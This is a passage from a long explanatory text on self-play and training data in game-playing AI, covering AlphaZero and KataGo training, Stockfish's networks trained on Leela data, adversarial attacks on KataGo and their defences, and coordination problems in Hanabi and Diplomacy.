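Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a new network is better than the old one. AlphaGo Zero played 400 test games and adopted the new network only if it won more than 55 percent. A new network that was only as strong as the old one would pass this test about 2 percent of the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated its network continuously, and Anthony and colleagues did not need one for Hex either, so the test seems to be a precaution that is often unnecessary.

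A program may also forget how to beat strategies that it no longer faces. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that some games are non-transitive, so strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats or draws with A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version could cycle through such strategies, beating its predecessor every time without becoming stronger overall.

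Keeping older games in the training data helps keep training stable. AlphaGo Zero drew its examples from its latest 500,000 games, or about 20 rounds of play. Search also helps, because it considers several replies to each move, not just the one the current opponent would choose. DeepMind reported smooth progress, without the swings or sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested. This result describes the program's average strength, so it could still have weaknesses in rare positions.

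### Moves that the search never tries

The search can also miss a good move because the network gives it a very low prior. Suppose that prior is 0.001, c is 1, and the search's top move has an average evaluation of 0.2. After 800 visits, the good move's total is 0.001 × √800, or about 0.03, which is still below 0.2, so the search hasn't tried it. Its training target is then zero, which pushes its prior even lower.

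AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero therefore mix random noise into the move priors at the current position, giving the network's prior a weight of three quarters and the noise a weight of one quarter. The noise adds up to 1 over the legal moves, and most of it usually falls on a few of them. If the neglected move receives half the noise, its prior rises to about 0.126, which is enough for the search to try it within the first dozen visits.

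Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, found that the search could drop a good move after a poor first evaluation. In KataGo's training, every move that the search tries in the current position must therefore receive at least √(2 × P × N) visits, where P is the move's prior and N is the total number of visits. A move with a prior of 0.126, for example, gets at least 12 of 600 visits. Most moves chosen by noise are bad, so KataGo removes the forced visits from the training target unless the move turns out well. Otherwise, the network would learn to propose those bad moves.

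Noise and forced visits make the program more likely to find a strange move in a position it reaches. They help little with kinds of positions that rarely occur in self-play, and people have beaten KataGo by steering games into some of these positions.

### The cost of the loop, and how KataGo reduced it

Most of the computation goes into generating games, because every move requires hundreds of network evaluations. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play its training games and 64 to train the networks. Wu estimates that DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go would have taken a single TPU about 41 years. Facebook's reproduction, ELF OpenGo, would have taken a single graphics processor about 74 years.

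KataGo passed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors of the type ELF had used. That is 1.4 processor-years, or roughly a fiftieth of ELF's computing, which Wu had to estimate. In each of three 400-game matches under different time settings, KataGo won between 239 and 254 games. To find the source of the savings, Wu ran shorter training runs of about two days, leaving out one technique each time.

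| Technique | Training time without it, compared with the full version |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and small shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forced visits, removed from the target afterwards | 1.25 times |

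Mixing long and short searches addresses a conflict within the self-play loop. Learning to estimate value requires many finished games, even if the play is slightly weaker, while learning move probabilities requires long searches. Early in its main run, KataGo used a full search of 600 visits on a quarter of its moves and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and it trained only on the positions with a full search. This averages 225 visits per move, so the same computing power produces about 2.7 times as many games as a full search on every move would, but only two thirds as many training positions.

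The result of a game is a noisy training signal, and predicting who will own each point on the board helps with this. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the loss alone doesn't show where it went wrong, but ownership labels for all 361 points show that the error was in the corner. Predicting ownership helped even after KataGo had reached roughly professional strength in these runs.

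Multiplying the six factors gives a saving of about ninefold, well short of fiftyfold. Wu suspects that several of the techniques matter more in longer runs, and that differences in software and hardware explain some of the rest.

The ownership and score predictions and the special inputs with their shortcuts are the two of the six that depend on knowledge of Go. Together they account for a factor of about 2.6. One of the inputs marks ladders, in which one player threatens to capture a group again and again, sometimes across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training. KataGo started from random play and used no human games, yet it learned considerably faster because its inputs and training targets reflected what people knew about Go.

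## Strong engines as the source of training data for other programs

AlphaZero's network learns from its own search, but a network can also learn from a different program, a method called distillation. Developers collect positions, have a strong engine (the teacher) label each one, and train a smaller or faster program (the student) to reproduce the labels. A label may be the teacher's evaluation of the position, its evaluation of every legal move, or just the move it would play. Labelling can take years of computing time, but the trained student answers almost instantly.

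### Stockfish's network

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts built by hand from chess concepts such as king safety. On 6 August 2020, the project added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the design came from shogi programs and runs fast on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

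In simplified form, the network's first layer adds together lists of numbers, one for each piece on its square. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the engine subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the list for a knight on f3, instead of adding up the lists for all the pieces again. This saves time, which matters because the search evaluates a huge number of positions per move.

The first networks learned from millions of positions, each evaluated by a search of moderate depth. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that the labels came from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. Human knowledge therefore still reached the networks indirectly, through those labels.

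The engine with the new network was 93 Elo points stronger than the one with the old formula in 60,000 fast games, and 89 points stronger in 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads. The network had learned to estimate without searching what the old formula needed a search to find, and the new engine could then use those estimates to search further.

### Blending the evaluation with the result

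Each training position comes with a search evaluation and the final result of the game. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, describes how Stockfish's training program mixes the two with a setting called lambda:

target = λ × (chance of winning according to the search) + (1 - λ) × (result)

At λ = 1 the network learns only from the evaluation, and at λ = 0 only from the result. The evaluation must first be converted to a number between 0 and 1. The hobby engine in *sable chess net* uses 1/(1 + e^(-s/400)), where s is the score in hundredths of a pawn, and sets λ to 0.9. A position that the search scores as two pawns ahead becomes 0.62, and the target also depends on how the game ended.

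| Result | Target with λ = 0.9 | Target with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Draw | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.12 |

A high λ trains the student mainly to match its teacher's evaluations, while a low λ gives more weight to the game's result, which doesn't depend on those evaluations but may reflect a blunder 40 moves later. Stockfish's developers have tried very different values. In July 2021 they trained a network with λ = 0.2 on about 16 billion positions generated with its predecessor, according to notes reprinted in Chess Engines Diary (2021).

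The training program also skips the many positions where the best move is a capture, because training on them produces worse networks. The notes on Sable suggest that this is because the outcome in such positions depends on a tactical sequence, which the search can work out but a quick evaluation can't.

### The switch to Leela's data

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learns through self-play, as AlphaZero did. The project's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's freely licensed data. *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021), also from the project, recounts how a Leela developer converted a few days of games into Stockfish's format that spring for an April Fools' joke.

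The immediate gain was small. The developers' test results in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) show an improvement of 3.6 ± 3.3 Elo points in 10,000 fast games and 2.7 ± 2.4 in 10,000 slower ones. But the new network had to beat one that was already very strong. Stockfish's announcement of version 14 credited much of that release's progress to combining billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

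When Stockfish 16 came out, Stockfish was winning the major engine tournaments, beating Leela in most of the finals. A weaker engine can still help train a stronger one if its evaluations contain something the stronger engine's lack. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report that their networks recognise trapped pieces and fortresses that top traditional engines struggle with. A fortress is a defensive setup that holds a draw despite the defender having less material.

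Sobczyk notes that Leela's data works better for retraining a network that has already learned from lower-quality data than for training one from scratch. He doesn't explain why, but the lower-quality data may cover more kinds of positions, which would let the network learn the basics from it and finer judgments from Leela's data.

The project's release announcements give these gains:

| Release | Elo gain | Change in evaluation or training |
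|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13 | At least 35 over version 12 | Network retrained on billions of positions |
| Stockfish 16 | Up to 50 over version 15 | New network design, continued use of Leela's data |
| Stockfish 16.1 | Up to 27 over version 16 | Handcrafted evaluation removed |
| Stockfish 17 | Up to 46 over version 16 | Continued use of Leela's data |
| Stockfish 18 | Up to 46 over version 17 | Over 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations |
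| Stockfish 19 | Up to 44 over version 18 | Hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network |

These figures cover everything that changed in a release, including the search, so they don't show how much the data contributed. The June 2021 tests are better evidence of the data's contribution, although they compare two particular networks rather than two data sources under equal conditions. By version 19, the latest release, Stockfish no longer contained a handcrafted evaluation, and a network from a self-play project labelled all its training positions.

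### Grandmaster-level chess without search

Stockfish uses its student network as part of a search. In a study first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how well a student network could play without search.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" took 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which a single processor thread would have needed more than 24 years to compute. The training used only the positions from the human games and ignored the players' moves and results.

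The largest model was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. It does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The team then ran a tournament between the model, Stockfish and several other programs.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
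|---|---|---|
| Student, 270 million adjustable numbers | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for labelling | – | 2711 |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | 2418 | 2858 |

The student is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it would score about 9 percent against it. On Lichess, the student reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the difference, they suggest that people resign lost positions where programs keep playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When the student's top five moves all looked almost certain to win, the team let Stockfish choose among them.

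Memorisation can't explain the student's strength, because new games quickly reach positions that were not in the training data. The student solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles in the main test, compared with 99.8 percent for its teacher, and only 1.33 percent of those puzzles began from a training position.

### Why the student stays below its teacher

The value of a chess position can depend on a single detail several moves ahead. Stockfish can find that detail by searching through the moves, while the student program must estimate the outcome with the same fixed amount of calculation for every position. Even rare errors matter, because a player who makes a losing blunder on 1 percent of moves will do so at least once in about a third of 40-move games.

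Leela and AlphaZero gained 440 and 478 points from search in the same tournament, close to the 412-point gap between the student and Stockfish. The comparison is rough because these programs also used their policy networks in the search, but it suggests that the student's lack of search could account for most of the gap.

A larger network might close some of the gap. Increasing the student from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling that size added only 40 more. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would be enough. Better design also helps. Monroe and Chalmers matched the earlier searchless models with a thirtieth of the computation.

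The labels also limit how well the student can play. A perfect copy of the teacher's evaluations would choose the same moves as the teacher. The student could do slightly better by averaging out random errors in the labels, but it would still learn any error that the teacher makes consistently. Stockfish's own network can exceed this limit because the engine adds a new search to what the network has learned.

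### Perfect labels from endgame tablebases

When only a few pieces remain, a computer can work out the correct result of every position. An endgame tablebase stores these results. Programmers build one backwards:

1. List every legal position with a given set of pieces, and mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
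3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures and pawn promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so programmers have to complete the tables for those sets first. The labels follow from the rules, without any judgment from a human or a machine. Tables now cover all endgames with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except positions where castling is still possible. Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions, so nobody can label the whole game this way.

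Tablebases can also correct other training data. Leela's developers use a tool that looks up the endgames in their self-play games. If the program reached a won endgame but only drew, the tool changes the recorded result to a win and applies the correction to earlier positions as well.

Christopher Whittington describes a more ambitious use in the forum thread *Games for Training NNUE?*. As he understood it, another developer trained a network on six-piece tablebase positions, used it to help label seven-piece positions, and continued backwards towards the opening. Only the six-piece labels are certain to be correct. Later networks could build on earlier ones' mistakes unless searches reach the exact results often enough to correct them.

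### Why training on machine data does not wear engines down

Language models can deteriorate when each generation learns only from text that the previous one produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this in Nature in 2024 and called it model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later output becomes repetitive and inaccurate.

Sampling alone can remove rare openings when one model is trained on another's games. Suppose an opening occurs in one game out of 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 new games. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the opening. A second model trained only on those games would have no examples of it, and neither would any model after that.

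Engines avoid this mainly because search and game results keep correcting the labels, as in AlphaZero's self-play. Developers also start many training games from random openings, which keeps unusual positions in the data.

Stockfish's developers then test each new network in games against the existing version. A network adopted in May 2026 won 8,549 fast games, lost 8,231 and drew 15,220, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026). The gain was only about 3 Elo points, and the network still had to pass a second test with slower games. A noticeably weaker network would be very unlikely to pass.

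### When the protection fails

The searchless student had no such correction, and it inherited a flaw from its labels. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the team converted every such report to a 100 percent chance of winning. Mate in three and mate in five therefore had the same label. The student sometimes switched between different ways to win without finishing the game, and could end up with a draw or even a loss, so the team used Stockfish to choose the moves in such positions.

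Search does not always correct an error either. In a fortress, an engine may count a material advantage worth three pawns and still show the same advantage after searching 20 moves ahead. Only the drawn result shows that the extra material is not enough to win. By the formula above, the target for this position would be 0.66 with λ = 0.9 and 0.54 with λ = 0.2, when the correct value is 0.5. Sobczyk also describes a filter that randomly skips some positions where the evaluation and the result disagree. It removes misleading results and helps with Leela's data, but it could also remove some of the draws that a network needs to learn about fortresses.

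The recorded game results can also be wrong. In Birchfield's forum thread *Leela data publicly available for use*, the developer Dietrich Kappe said that a network trained on converted self-play games was about 80 Elo points weaker than one trained on his other data. Ignoring the game results in training reduced the gap to about 20 points. He suspected that the cause was the random moves programs make in training games to add variety, since one such move can lose a winning position. His test was informal, but Leela's developers also found it better to use fewer positions from the first 50 half-moves of each game, because of random blunders. In another case, described in the thread *Pytorch NNUE training*, developers found a bug in the recorded results that cast doubt on every training run that had used them.

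Test matches reveal errors only if those errors lose games. If a new network and its predecessor both misjudge the same rare type of position, neither is likely to steer the game towards it, and the new network can pass the test while still making the error.

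## Positions that self-play misses

A program's average strength is its expected score over the positions and opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is its expected score against the opponent that does best against it. Self-play mainly improves average strength, because the program practises each kind of position only about as often as it comes up in the program's own games.

Suppose a kind of position comes up in one game out of 100,000, and the program always loses from it. This lowers its average score by at most 0.001 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of an Elo point. A 400-game test match would have a 0.4 percent chance of including such a position. But an opponent who can create one in nine games out of ten will win at least 90 percent of the time.

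Game theorists call this weakness exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game where the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player averages at least 0.5 against anyone. A program's exploitability is the best possible opponent's average score against the program, minus 0.5. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but any actual opponent's average score gives a lower bound. If an opponent averages 0.97, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47.

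Idealised versions of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real program plays a limited number of games. If both sides undervalue the same plan, neither tries it, so no result corrects the error.

### Training an attacker against a fixed KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such errors in KataGo by training adversarial policies, which are programs meant only to beat one particular opponent. The attacker used KataGo's own learning method with two main changes. First, it played against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt, and it learned only from its own moves. Second, when its search reached a position with KataGo to move, it used the move probabilities from KataGo's network instead of its own. The team could query that network but did not use its weights.

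The attacker first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo without search, because an attacker that loses every game learns slowly. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger network or to one with more search.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the rules for computer play gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but only about 15 percent when KataGo had eight visits per move. The team then prohibited KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker. This produced a much more serious attack and took about 14 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo's network.

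### The encircled group

The empty points next to a group of stones are called its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. The second attacker uses this rule against a group shaped like a ring:

1. It places a small group that looks dead in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
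4. It fills the ring's liberties and captures everything, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could normally save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent before move 10. The attacker began setting up the small group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent until late in the game, and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

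The closed ring itself seems to cause the error. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu wrote that in many such positions, editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the other tactical features are preserved. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, moving or recolouring one or two stones. The edits hardly changed the score or the best moves, but they dramatically changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks. Large rings are very rare in normal games, so programs get few chances to learn about them through self-play.

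### How much search helps

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all these games. Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman at a few hundred visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo played only 50 games at 10 million visits, so its true loss rate at that setting could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. It still lost most of those games, even though that much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

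Deeper search helps if it reaches the capture, because the rules then remove the stones regardless of how the network evaluates the position. In ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, KataGo had chosen losing moves with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. The attacker then learned to set its traps further ahead. In games that the attacker won, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before it when KataGo used 10 million. In five other positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

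### An attacker that loses to beginners

The attacker's score of 97.3 percent corresponds to an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but it plays Go poorly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the game records in *Human games*. It also played more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

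The attacker modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have made it lose some games. Still, the results form a cycle: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat a 17-kyu player, and the 17-kyu player beats the attacker. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player only one number.

KataGo's early networks were sometimes harder to trick than later ones. When far ahead, one of them made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happened to save the threatened group, although there was no sign that the network had detected the trap.

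### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the games of the program that had found the attack and learned to carry it out himself. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on KGS. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* notes that he had no further computer help during these games.

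Pelrine also gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones and won every time. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones when he beat KataGo with a carefully prepared opening in 2026. A professional with nine stones should almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine's wins are therefore little evidence of his general strength relative to KataGo, but they do show that a person can exploit the flaw reliably. He had a plan he could use in game after game, while Lee Sedol's move 78 had exposed an error in one position.

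He also beat KataGo and another Go program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. The automated attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo without any training against them. Other players have used the ring attack against several more programs, so the weakness can't be due only to KataGo's network.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program, which is a harder test than replaying an old attack because new attackers can adapt to the defense.

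The first defence was already part of KataGo's training. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 the attacker lost all 50 test games against a network searching with 32 visits per move. After further training of the attacker, the attack worked again with small changes.

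The team also found a new attack that needs no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents it from recapturing. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this "gift attack" and from the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91 percent to zero, and the ring attack's fell from 65 percent to 3 percent. The team then trained another ring attacker, which won 75 percent of its games.

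For the second defence, the team alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker more than 95 percent of the time with 256 visits, but the next attacker usually found another variation of the ring.

The third defence changed the network design. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu had suggested it might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. The team built a Go program around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, and trained it by self-play.

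| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, May 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
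| Chosen positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, which the team trained separately against the nine-round program, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The nine-round defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo network won 66 percent of games against the defended one when both had 4,096 visits.

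The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the vulnerability. It is weaker evidence about transformers in general, because this one had little training and needed tens of thousands of visits to play at the level of the best humans. As it trained, it became both stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program that only plays an opponent with its own habits has little incentive to explore.

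The newest network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that month, but they left it out because adapting their software would have taken extra work. Their results therefore don't establish how well the networks of 2025 and 2026 resist such attacks. Wu's additions had already stopped the known attacks twice, so a new test would have to include freshly trained attackers.

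### People choose the position, the program plays the moves

When Wu introduced KataGo, he described it as learning only from self-play with search. Self-play with search still produces the moves in its training games, but people now choose some of the starting positions.

This practice is older than the ring attack. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, published *Updates and a New Run*, which describes a week of training on a single classical problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120. Thomas Redecker, who had helped write a modern analysis of the problem, had pointed out ways that all modern programs failed on it. Wu contacted him and then started about 70 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in the problem.

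Tseng and colleagues, citing Wu, report that about 14 percent of self-play games in KataGo's main training start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. The positions include Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. Training on them helps KataGo analyse human games, which often contain situations it would not create itself.

A person can supply such a position without knowing the right move, because KataGo plays on from there against itself, as in any other training game. Unlike in imitation learning, it does not copy human moves.

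Seeding changes how often a position appears in self-play. If large rings occurred naturally in one game out of 100,000, starting 0.08 percent of games from them would make them about 80 times as common. Wu also spent several hours adding contrasting positions by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn which differences decide the outcome. Go players online later found other kinds of ring, and the share of games started from ring positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

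A test of the data threshold could easily miss the effect of this kind of human data. If a version of KataGo trained with the chosen positions played a match against one trained without them, their games might hardly ever include a ring. The seeded version could score 50 percent and still be much harder to exploit.

### Whether closing the gaps requires people

These failures may be evidence that human scrutiny is still useful after a program can beat the best human players. An amateur who knows about the ring attack can defend against it almost every time, while KataGo needed many training examples to stop one version and then lost to the next. People could also see what the versions had in common and use that to choose positions.

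A person who can correct KataGo in these positions is not necessarily a useful partner. Tseng and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who decides when a human should take over. In a real game, the human would have to recognise the danger while KataGo's estimated chance of winning was still 99 percent.

The way these flaws were found also weakens the case for human scrutiny. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaws before their program did. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers call one of the later attacks difficult for people to learn and say it takes more precision against a program that searches more. Pelrine did beat the December 2023 network when it played without search, and Tseng and colleagues report that a person also repeated one of the later ring attacks against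 it.

These positions may also be gaps in the training data that more varied machine training could close without human help. The nine-round defence used no hand-picked positions, and its final attacker won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 56 percent for the best attacker against the May 2024 network. Because the networks and attackers differed, these results don't show that the automated method is better, but it was at least competitive.

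The main problem was the computing needed to find the attacks, which took 5,114 days on a single graphics processor, about 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attacks requiring less computing could supply a large enough collection to train on. They also propose training against a population of different opponents, or using methods that aim directly at an unexploitable strategy. One of these methods, DeepNash, has worked in Stratego, a board game with a far larger tree of possible games than Go.

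Neither approach had produced a Go program that withstood new attackers by the time of the study, so it remains unclear whether programs can fix these weaknesses without human help. Until they can, a developer can stop a known attack with a few hours of work, even if a program found the attack.

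## Games and purposes for which human data keeps its value

Chess and Go engines need little from human games beyond some rare positions, largely because both games have two players with opposite interests. But when a program has to cooperate with people or predict what they will do, human games contain information that self-play can't produce.

### Why a zero-sum program can ignore its opponent's habits

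A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average score against every opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only raise it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

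Equilibrium strategies are also compatible when two teams train programs separately and reach different ones. Program 1 averages at least v against any opponent, and Program 2 holds any opponent to an average of at most v. Program 1 therefore averages exactly v against Program 2, and neither program could do better by adapting to the other's strategy.

This no longer holds when players share an interest. Suppose two players each choose left or right without talking, and both get the score in the table.

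| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses left | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. A program trains by playing both roles, and at first it chooses left 51 percent of the time. Left then scores 0.51 on average and right scores 0.49, so training makes left more likely. Eventually both copies always choose left and score 1. A second run starts at 49 percent, ends up always choosing right, and also scores 1. But if a copy from the first run plays with a copy from the second, they score 0 every time. More training wouldn't help, because each program already has a perfect score when it plays with a copy of itself.

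Suppose two players score 1 if they both choose left or both choose right, and 0 otherwise. If 90 percent of people choose left, a program that always chooses left averages 0.9 with a random person, and one that always chooses right averages 0.1. The rules are the same for left and right, so only data about people can show which program will work with them.

### Hanabi: partners who have never met

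Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a turn to give a partner a hint about the colour or rank of that partner's cards, and together they score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. The game ends after three wrong plays.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 programs with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then paired each program with a copy of itself and with the other programs trained by the same method.

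| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The programs trained by plain self-play had developed hint conventions that programs from other training runs did not share. One used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

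Other-Play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels. If J is the average score of two strategies played together, ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so during training each player sees them shuffled differently. A code such as "blue means discard" fails because the partner may see a different colour. Codes based on rank can still work, because the rules order the ranks. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a program trained with Other-Play that nearly always signals a playable card by hinting at its rank.

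Other-Play needs the rules to distinguish between options. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the nine average 0.11, while Other-Play picks the tenth lever, the only one with a different payoff, and gets 0.9. In the left-right game, the rules treat both options the same, so Other-Play can't average more than 0.5 with a stranger.

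Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play program, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play program, averaging 9.15. This self-play program had scored 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its high score with unfamiliar programs didn't carry over to people.

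Later work narrowed the gap between playing with familiar and unfamiliar programs but did not solve this problem. In three-player Hanabi, one version of the method in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) scored 20.52 with itself and 20.41 with programs from other runs. It scored only 13.10 with Clone Bot, a program trained on human games as a stand-in for people. Clone Bot's mistakes may explain part of the drop. Although the method uses no human games, this test needed them to train Clone Bot.

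### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and attacks often need support from another player's unit, whose order must match the attack exactly. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they can only show what they intend through their moves.

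The seven scores always add up to 100 percent, but two players can still gain together while a third loses. A fixed total therefore doesn't make an equilibrium strategy safe when there are more than two players.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) built the first neural-network player for Diplomacy in *No Press Diplomacy*. They trained it on more than 150,000 human games, then had it play itself. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78 percent over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked. Like KataGo, it had weaknesses, and a program trained specifically to beat it won 90.5 percent of the time.

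In the seven-player game, one program played against six copies of another. Seven equal players would average 14.3 percent each.

| Single program | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, based on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run supplies the six |
| Program similar to DORA, started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
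| Program similar to DORA, started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot scored only 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply a weak player. As in the left-right game, each training run seems to have settled on its own conventions. The program that started from human games did well among SearchBots because its conventions were close to theirs, but it failed among DORAs.

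### Planning with a penalty for unusual moves

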